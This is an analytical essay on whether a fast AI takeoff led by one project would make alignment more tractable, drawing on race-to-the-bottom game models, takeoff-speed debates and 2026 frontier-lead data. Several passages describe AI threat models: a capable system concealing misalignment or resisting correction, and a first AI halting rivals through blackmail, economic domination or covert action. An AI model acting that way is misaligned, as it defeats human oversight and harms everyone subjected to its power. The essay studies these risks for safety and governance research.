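# Would a fast AI takeoff led by a single project make alignment more tractable?

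## The claim and its parts

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human researchers to systems far beyond them. People expect it because AI systems could do AI research. Once a system does that research as well as its makers, it can help build a better successor, which can help build the next one. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or longer.

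Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend rather than conflicting goals of its own. Developers can usually notice when a weak system is misaligned and retrain it or switch it off. A system far more capable than its developers might conceal the misalignment or resist correction. For that reason, most people who worry about catastrophe from AI would prefer a slow takeoff, in which developers encounter each kind of failure in a weaker system before they build a stronger one.

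A minority reverse this preference in one case, a fast takeoff led by a single project. A single project is one developer (a company, a state programme or a merger of several) that is alone at the frontier or far ahead of everyone else. Its lead is its distance from the next project, usually measured in calendar time. In a fast takeoff, a one-month lead might amount to an enormous gap in ability but would still leave only one month for safety work.

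### Speed and concentration

Speed and concentration are easily confused because many older stories about AI include both. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) distinguishes them. It uses "take-off" for the transition from some level of AI beyond that of 2021 to a much higher and riskier level, and it separates five ideas that people tend to bundle under the word. A fast take-off happens very rapidly. A discontinuous one happens much faster than historical trends would have predicted. A concentrated one leaves a single actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else. An intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth in AI capabilities caused by AI speeding up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, a particular system improves itself and then uses the improvement to do so again, though this loop can peter out.

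The argument about a lone leader depends mostly on the distinction between a concentrated take-off and an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a steep rise in capabilities, and it can happen at one developer or at many. If ten companies each set their own AI systems to work on AI research, all ten could have one at the same time. One developer could also get far ahead without any such feedback loop, for example if its government gave it nearly all the chips. Carlsmith notes that a take-off can be fast and still leave no actor far ahead of another. His definition of a concentrated take-off also covers the awkward case in which the actor far ahead is the misaligned AI system rather than the people who built it.

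That gives four combinations:

| | One project far ahead | Many projects close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One AI system begins to improve itself and becomes superintelligent within weeks, before any other project gets to the same point | Several companies with nearly the same methods and hardware all go from human level to far beyond it in the same few months |
| **Slow takeoff** | The leading developers merge into one project, which takes ten years over the same passage | Several companies release somewhat better models year after year, and none gets far ahead |

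The merger in the lower left cell is a case of centralisation, which means combining several projects into one by decision (a merger, a nationalisation, a treaty) rather than through one project pulling ahead of the rest. Companies have at least hinted at this. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites a clause in the company's charter about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of development.

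A takeoff can also move from one cell to another. OpenAI expected even a transition that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". Several companies might stay close for years before one pulls ahead in the last few months.

### The argument in steps

Nobody has published a canonical version. Reconstructed from its scattered parts, the argument has four premises:

1. A fast takeoff leaves one project far ahead of the rest.
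2. A project without close rivals can afford to be careful.
3. Fewer projects at the frontier mean fewer chances that one of them causes a disaster.
4. If the leader's AI is aligned, the leader can use it to stop later projects from failing catastrophically.

The conclusion is that alignment is more tractable in a fast takeoff with one leader than in a slow takeoff with many competitors.

Race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work or move faster because a rival might arrive first, makes the second premise plausible. As Carlsmith describes it, time spent on alignment is time not spent scaling up capabilities, so a developer who would have been careful in a secure position takes more risk when a rival is close, and the rival may then do the same. The premise about the number of developers does not depend on a race. Developers differ in how cautious they are and how far they trust their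 own tests, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless or mistaken.

The last premise requires a leader that can reliably stop every later project from building a dangerous AI, which takes much more than a good product and a head start. Such a leader has something close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. It may also have to set up something close to what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its position.

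Only the first premise concerns speed. The other three concern having a single leader, and they would be equally plausible if governments had merged every project and the joint effort took twenty years. The argument therefore supports concentrating development in one project, and a fast takeoff is one way to do that. Premises 2 to 4 give no reason to prefer a fast takeoff to a slow one led by a single project, unless centralising development by other means looks hopeless.

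The argument also has gaps. A leader that is able to be careful may still not be. And the premise about stopping later failures applies only if the leader's AI is already aligned, so it gives no reason to expect that first alignment to succeed.

Critics make two main objections. The first is that a fast takeoff leaves so little time to find and correct mistakes that the leader has to get alignment right almost on the first attempt. The second is that a project far enough ahead to stop all its rivals could also impose its will on everyone else, even if its AI does exactly what the project intends.

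### What "more tractable" could mean

Alignment might become more tractable in three ways. Suppose no one yet has a test that can tell an honest AI system from one that behaves well only while people are watching. The test might become easier to discover, so that the same researchers with the same budget are more likely to find it. Developers might take more care, for instance by keeping a powerful system switched off until somebody has the test. Or the test might stay as hard to find, and developers as careful, as before, but only one developer in the world would need to run it instead of thirty.

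Each of these can hold without the others, and the four premises support them very unevenly. The absence of close rivals affects how careful the leader can be. A smaller number of projects, and a leader who can stop the later ones, both affect how many systems somebody has to align. None of the premises makes the technical problem itself easier. A leader without close rivals might make more technical progress by spending another year looking for the test, but the problem would be just as difficult, and the leader would need to have that year.

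Speed by itself probably makes the technical problem of alignment harder. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the first AI with humanlike research abilities might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers can develop adequate safety measures. They also worried that the winner of an arms race might be the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed. The claim is therefore best read as being about how much care developers take and how many projects there are, and any gain from these has to outweigh the probable technical loss from speed.

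### Yudkowsky and the first mover

The idea that only one project has to succeed goes back to a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or a small group defects, and Yudkowsky dismisses such strategies as unworkable. A majority strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries, and it can sometimes work if its supporters have decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to cross some threshold. Yudkowsky observes that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than changing global politics.

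On this account, the kind of strategy that can work for AI depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. A majority strategy is enough if the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. Researchers then copy one another's successes, laws penalise the careless, and some failures are survivable. In the worst case, one AI can destroy humanity despite all the friendly ones, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

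What he calls the first-mover effect lies between those. On this view, the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to pass some key threshold. The view rests on two assumptions. The first is that an unfriendly AI that passes the threshold first can wipe out humanity. The second is that a friendly AI that passes it first can prevent a hostile AI from coming into existence or doing harm, or find some other way to keep people safe. The second assumption is nearly word for word the premise that an aligned leader can stop later failures.

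Three examples illustrate the definition. In the first, self-improvement reaches superintelligence within weeks, and projects are so sparse that no other gets there in time (the upper left cell of the table). In the second, two AIs are almost level, but one solves protein folding three days before the other and has working nanotechnology six hours before it, which lets it disable its rival. In the third, the first AI to absorb the Internet keeps that resource from all others, then halts or slows competing projects through economic domination, blackmail or covert action.

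In a near-tie, the winner can prevent later failures, so the fourth premise holds. But its developers had strong reason to cut corners, because a rival was only days or hours behind. A first-mover effect therefore does not by itself relieve race pressure. It may well increase the pressure if developers believe in the effect, because coming second is then worth so little.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely and treated them as a hard condition to plan for. He found it encouraging that "We only need to get Friendly AI right in one place and one time", but discouraging that someone has to do so on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. He called the technical challenge extremely difficult and said that faster-growing AIs make it greater. He prepared for the fast case out of caution, because a design that stays friendly through a sudden jump should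 also stay friendly through a gradual rise, while the reverse does not hold. If the jumps never came, he expected that people could switch to a majority strategy and be no worse off for the extra work. The chapter supplies an important part of the argument, but it does not conclude that a fast takeoff would make alignment more tractable or present one as something to hope for.

The modern claim is about aligned AI, whereas that chapter was about Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky and colleagues define as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. An aligned AI, as the term is used here, does what its developers intend, and the developers may not be benevolent. An aligned first mover could therefore serve a tyrant, which a friendly one by definition would not. This makes the worry about concentrated power a stronger objection to the modern argument than to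 the original.

### Who holds the view

Hardly anyone defends the claim at length. The clearest endorsement is a comment in an online forum discussion about whether AI progress should go faster or slower. The commenter considered takeoff speed together with timelines, the time left before takeoff begins. They argued that a slower takeoff lowers the risk of accidents, because developers can iterate on the technical problem, but raises the economic and competitive pressure to deploy unsafe models. They thought most of the risk came from that pressure and from the technical problem remaining unsolved, so they tentatively judged long timelines with a fast takeoff to be the safest of the four combinations. Someone replied that a slow takeoff would also bring warning shots (early failures that are alarming but survivable) and better governance, and so less pressure to rush. The commenter agreed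 that this effect was real but did not expect it to outweigh the extra time for competition, though they said they were not confident.

An anonymous participant in another thread reached the same ranking by arguing that a very fast takeoff would probably produce a singleton, which could then coordinate against later dangers. This person also favored a fast takeoff partly to avoid futures full of suffering. That benefit would remain even if the takeoff killed everyone, so it isn't evidence that alignment gets easier. In both comments, the fast takeoff comes after a long wait during which the technical work gets done. Neither commenter recommends a fast takeoff that starts soon.

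The opposite ranking, which treats a slow takeoff as safer, has had much more prominent backing. OpenAI said that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one, that a slower takeoff was easier to make safe, and that it wanted to minimise situations with only one chance to get things right. It added in a footnote, reproduced in the forum copy *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. Part of the reasoning was that starting early leaves less of a compute overhang, which is idle hardware that a new method could suddenly exploit. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* explains this reasoning and acknowledges that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, if they were achievable.

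Some related positions fall short of supporting the claim. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares seeking a strategic advantage with cooperative development and a global moratorium, and finds seeking an advantage more viable when timelines are short or alignment is moderately difficult. That argument is about having a lead and does not depend on a fast takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend extra work on fast-takeoff scenarios as a hedge, even for people who think such a takeoff undesirable. Sarma has written in defence of a hard (very fast) takeoff, and there are a few supportive forum comments, but the view that a fast takeoff under one leader would help remains a minority one with no organised group behind it.

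## Does a fast takeoff leave one project in front?

A project's lead can be measured in time or in ability. A fast takeoff increases the leader's advantage in ability over its nearest rival, but does not by itself put it further ahead in time.

### From months to ability

Suppose two projects improve at the same exponential rate and the follower is always some months behind. The leader has then been through a few more doublings than the follower, and the number of extra doublings is the lead divided by the doubling time. So the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

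2^(lead / doubling time)

With a lead of two months, this comes to:

| Capability doubles every | Extra doublings | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/6 | 1.12 times |
| 4 months | 1/2 | 1.41 times |
| half a month | 4 | 16 times |

"Capability" here means any quantity that doubles, such as the length of task an AI system can finish on its own. Nobody knows how much military or economic power a sixteenfold gap on such a measure would give the leader.

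In every row, the leader still has only two months for safety work before the follower catches up. Very short leads also start to matter as growth speeds up. When capability doubles every half month, a lead of two and a half days produces the same 1.12 capability ratio as a two-month lead when capability doubles once a year.

The formula assumes that both projects grow at the same rate and that nothing leaks or gets copied. If the growth rates differ, the lead changes over time. Suppose the follower reaches the leader's starting level after two months and then doubles every five months, while the leader doubles every four. After 20 months the leader has doubled five times. The follower reaches that level in month 27, so the lead has grown from two months to seven.

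Having better AI systems to do its research doesn't by itself lengthen a leading project's lead in time. If each project's rate of progress depends only on what it has already achieved, the follower passes through the same stages at the same speeds, just later. The lead stays the same length even if growth is so explosive that capability heads to infinity at a finite date, although the gap in capability becomes enormous.

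The lead will lengthen only if the leader has something that the follower will still lack when it reaches the same point, such as more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which a company with more capable AI earns more revenue, uses it to buy more computing power and data, and so improves its AI further. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. The loop favours whoever can turn a small technical edge into customers or investment, though a rival with rich backers may have the money without that edge.

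### Takeoffs shorter than the lead

Bostrom's argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual time gap between projects. His categories differ from the ones used here. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

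If the nearest rival is several months behind and the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. If its length is moderate, either could happen.

Bostrom also expected progress to speed up partway through a takeoff, because after a point he calls the crossover, the AI itself supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage, reports his view that a project that reached strong superintelligence months ahead of its competitors might have time to deal with them and set up a singleton. He thought the acceleration after the crossover made the leader more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". So even the best-known argument that speed favours a single winner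 allows for one in a slower takeoff.

A fast takeoff leaves one project in front only if the lead lasts until the takeoff and the takeoff happens inside one project. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the second condition on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008.

Yudkowsky expected growth to be local, meaning that one project's AI would outgrow the rest of the world through recursive self-improvement, with little outside help. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily trade what they had learned, and this difficulty would keep the gains from spreading.

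Hanson expected growth to be spread across many teams. In his view, most progress consists of many small innovations, and each team produces at most a small share of the ones it uses. Teams buy tools from one another and copy what works. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously without any one town or firm outgrowing everyone else combined. But he also thought that in the next transition the whole economy might come to double in weeks or months.

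Hanson's scenario is therefore a very fast takeoff with no single leader. He and Yudkowsky could have agreed on every growth rate and still disagreed about the first premise, because it depends on whether a project can keep its gains to itself and do without other projects' gains. AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's scenario, with several companies using similar methods and taking turns in the lead. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because his claim was about what happens once AI systems do most of the research.

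### One winner from a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff could also leave one project in front, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He started from a forecast he had heard from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A takeoff at that speed would last years, which many people thought ruled out a single winner.

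Kokotajlo's argument begins with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in that era could have conquered them. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Leads of that size are fairly common among technology companies.

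Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that a winner would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In this model, every project can use all public innovations plus those it has kept secret. The project with the largest stock of secret innovations is ahead of all the others, even if it produces only a small part of the world's new ideas. Its advantage in the model also grows, since having more ideas helps it find more.

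Innovations spread through leaks, spies and products that others can copy. Kokotajlo expected none of these to speed up 10 to 100 times, because the people and institutions would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He also did not expect leading labs to be forced to sell everything they had, since investors and parent companies already tolerate years of losses. He put the chance that one project would gain the ability to dominate the world at 30% or more, but cautioned that he was arguing from historical analogy and was not a historian.

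By January 2021 he had withdrawn the central step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they still reach the motorway three seconds apart.

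Shared research makes things worse for the leader. Suppose the leading project discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public research. Most of the acceleration then helps its rivals just as much. Its lead in capability still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. If the world starts innovating ten times faster, secrets that used to give the leader a three-year lead now give it about four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need ten times as many secrets.

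A commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. By the formula above, if the lead and the doubling time both shrink tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the gap in capability. A speed-up that everybody shares would then leave the leader about as dominant as before, but with a tenth of the time.

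Kokotajlo kept part of his original view, that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. He also pictured such a corporation capturing a government through lobbying and activism, which is far easier than defeating it in a war. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not think a smaller entity such as a company would.

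A fast takeoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for one project to end up in front. One can also emerge from a slow takeoff if a company or country does an outsized share of the research, or if governments merge the projects. Even in a fast takeoff, there may be no single leader if the gains spread to other projects, or if two projects start their takeoffs a few days apart. Speed does turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in ability, and it gives rivals less time to catch up. The premise that a fast takeoff leaves one project in front is most plausible when the takeoff is shorter than that project's lead and is driven by discoveries that stay inside the project.

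### How rivals catch up

The quickest way to erase a lead is to steal the leader's model. A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without paying to train it. The thief immediately matches the leader's current system, however far ahead the leader was. The thief doesn't get the leader's chips or its staff's experience, so a gap may open again. But a stolen system that does AI research well would help the thief build its next model.

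Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his essay series Situational Awareness that China had a clear path to becoming competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security. This is a serious problem for the argument that one project would stay in front, because a faster takeoff makes the leader's weights more valuable every week and stealing them takes no longer than before.

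Most other ways for a rival to catch up are slower. Reading and reproducing published research takes weeks or months. Engineers who change employers bring knowledge of what worked, but recruiting them also takes time. In fast following, a rival sees from a released product that something is possible and works out how to do it, sometimes by training on the product's outputs. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be over before much of this could happen, but one lasting a year would leave time for it unless the leading labs stopped publishing research and releasing products, as Kokotajlo expected them to.

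Sharing can also make the takeoff fast. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models AI research with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if the number is above one, and fade if it is below one.

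Burtsev then links several labs through shared science, shared software and a common labour market. The field's combined reproduction number can then exceed one even when each lab's own number is below one. In an example with invented numbers, two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined number is 1.1, so together they take off.

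In this example, the two labs converge as they accelerate, which counts against the first premise. An improvement that both labs have is amplified, because 0.7 and 0.4 add up to more than one, but an advantage that only one has fades as each lab absorbs the other's gains. A lab that cut itself off to protect its secrets would drop back to 0.7 and stop accelerating. Burtsev's model is purely theoretical and describes small changes around an existing path, so it doesn't show how strong the sharing between real labs is. If the sharing is weak and one lab's own figure is above one, the result is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

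### The frontier in 2026

The best public record of who leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the index, found in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

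That count is by model, so it goes up even when a company replaces its own best model. Companies have therefore held the lead for longer than seven weeks on average. The index also leaves out systems that developers keep private, so a secretive leader could be further ahead than its score suggests. Still, the top models have not been far apart. Epoch AI calculates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it rises about two points in seven weeks.

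Developers outside the leading group are months behind. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag varies by skill, and the October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average.

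These leads are short compared with a takeoff lasting years but long compared with one lasting days. By the formula, a seven-week lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival with a doubling time of four months, and about nine times as capable with a doubling time of half a month. For the open-weight models, which lag by four months, the gap grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 256. Leads as small as today's could therefore leave one project far more capable than its rivals if the takeoff were fast enough and the rivals stayed the same amount of time behind. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

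Whether such a takeoff is near depends on how much AI now speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without outside growth in staff or computing power. On their estimates, a 15% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about one point on Epoch's index, and 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. Progress would therefore keep accelerating if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

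The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The paper says the engineers very likely overestimated their speed-up, so 9% may be too high. But the return per point appears to be rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add.

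The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold, and using that in its equation lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Up-to-date numbers for research effort would raise it again, because labs now use far more AI labour than they did when those estimates were made. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

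If the loop becomes self-sustaining, the leading lab would probably not be alone for long. Rivals a few weeks behind with similar methods would reach the same point a few weeks later, unless they lacked the chips. The leader would end up far ahead only if most of the takeoff happened in those weeks, or if it had an advantage its rivals could not copy.

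## Fewer rivals and the pressure to cut safety work

The second premise is that a project without close rivals has time to be careful. Much of the formal work on this question builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a short model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. The paper calculates how much safety each team would give up to finish first, and how that amount changes with the number of teams.

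### The race model

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

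A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams when µ = 1, but by only a quarter of that gap when µ = 4.

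Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose they know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it is better off by se whenever it wins in a rival's place. The total gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk ε, which matters only if the team wins, so it comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

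s = µ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero. An extra rival doesn't increase the reward for cutting a corner here. It makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

If each team knows only its own capability x, stronger teams can afford to be more careful. In equilibrium a team chooses

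s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

and complete safety once x reaches en − e + 1. The strongest team still wins. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

If everybody knows everybody's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Call the leader's safety s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to challenge as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, and this holds when s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

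s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. For larger µ, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n), added to it.

These are the resulting risks of disaster, with two teams before the slash and five after it:

| What teams know | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
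|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% / 80% | 0% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Only their own | 67% / 83% | 56% / 72% | 4.7% / 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 67% / 83% | 42% / 67% | 12.0% / 26.5% |

The formulas apply only to races between at least two teams. (Putting n = 1 into either of the last two gives a 50% risk at µ = 1 and e = 1, but that result is meaningless.) A lone team finishes first whatever it does, so its payoff is s. It therefore chooses s = 1, and the risk is zero. At µ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to one lowers the risk more than going from five to two.

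However, that zero comes from the model's assumptions. In the model, a team can always choose complete safety, and doing so only lowers its score. If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, a lone team can be as careful as it likes and still fail.

More teams usually mean more danger, but when each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two at µ = 4 and e = 0.5. A team takes every precaution if its capability is above 1.5 in a two-team race, or above 3 in a five-team race. The winner falls below this threshold more often with five teams (24% of races against 14%), but usually only by a little, because it is the best of five. The average risk in those races is therefore one in six, instead of one in three with two teams. At this level of enmity, the reversal begins at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%, so extra teams help only when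 there is little danger left.

Lowering enmity between teams can reduce risk as much as having fewer rivals. With two teams and µ at 1, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. To reduce the number of teams, they recommend encouraging groups to merge, which is a form of centralisation that doesn't require a fast takeoff.

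### The same resources in more hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of the industry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

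If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. A firm that controls the whole pool gains from speed only by having AGI sooner. If ten firms control a tenth each, each can also use speed to beat the other nine to AGI. Total speed and the conditional doom risk (the chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI) both rise.

The model also has a critical market size, a number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. In an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that firms in the larger market race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology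 while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that would bind their rivals too.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the conditional doom risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because developers can invest in safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Restricting computing power for every firm might backfire in an industry that is already concentrated.

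Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments", which is much weaker than claiming that one firm is always best. They say the same of commitment devices, which let one firm convince its rivals that it will move cautiously, so that they slow down in response. They also see merit in a cautious public project, which could make the race safer even though it would add a competitor. So even in their model, which focuses on the number of projects, other factors matter too.

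### Neither model contains a takeoff

Both models end when somebody builds the first powerful AI, so neither covers what happens afterwards or how long it takes. In the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, "speed" refers to how soon AGI arrives, which is sooner when there are many firms. Merging firms that share a fixed pool would delay it. The benefit in both models comes from having fewer rivals, not from a fast takeoff.

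In the model, when all the competitors know each other's capability, a large enough gap makes the leader perfectly careful. The gap here is how many precautions the leader can take and still finish first, which is closer to a lead in time than a lead in ability. A fast takeoff widens the lead in ability but does not by itself lengthen the lead in time, so this result does not clearly support the argument.

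The model also gives a way to quantify the extra race pressure from believing in a first-mover effect, because that belief corresponds to a higher e. At µ = 1, increasing e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from zero to 50% for two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's.

### One rival can be enough

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds severe race pressure with only two players. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would ruin both players no matter who caused it. If a developer expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI should the developer wait, its expected loss from disaster is the same whether it deploys or waits, so only the prize for being first affects its choice. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't make the developer more cautious. It only increases the number of situations in which both players deploy despite a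 negative expected value, which Tan calls the suicide region.

A lone developer can avoid the disaster by waiting, because nobody else will deploy. This is probably the clearest explanation of why having no rivals might differ in kind from having few. It also sets a demanding standard for a single project. A merger of every American lab would not meet it if the managers expected a Chinese project to go ahead anyway.

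Researchers disagree about whether the danger of a disaster restrains the players. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that two players can settle into stable cooperation when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. They modelled a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan, who discusses their work, assumes that the rival is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms approaching a rising safety threshold under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their finding that the firms keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high.

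They also found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues had found the race safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The disagreement matters because a single project is most likely to stay ahead if it keeps its discoveries secret. Secrecy might stop rivals from reacting to a narrow gap, but it would also stop them from seeing that the leader had slowed down.

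A developer's caution may have little effect while a rival is close. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models players who decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete with each other. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less powerful. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if some care much more about avoiding catastrophe than others.

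There is little evidence from actual behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other. Each round, a player chose Safe development and moved one step, or chose Unsafe development, moved one and a half steps and received a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Every Unsafe choice increased the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

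The results supported neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest regression. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant and disappeared when the regression left out first-round choices.

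That is weak support for the idea that a comfortable lead makes people careful. In the same data, winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers. The rules made that likely because Unsafe moves are faster, but the same may be true of cutting corners in real races. A project that takes the lead that way might not become careful afterward.

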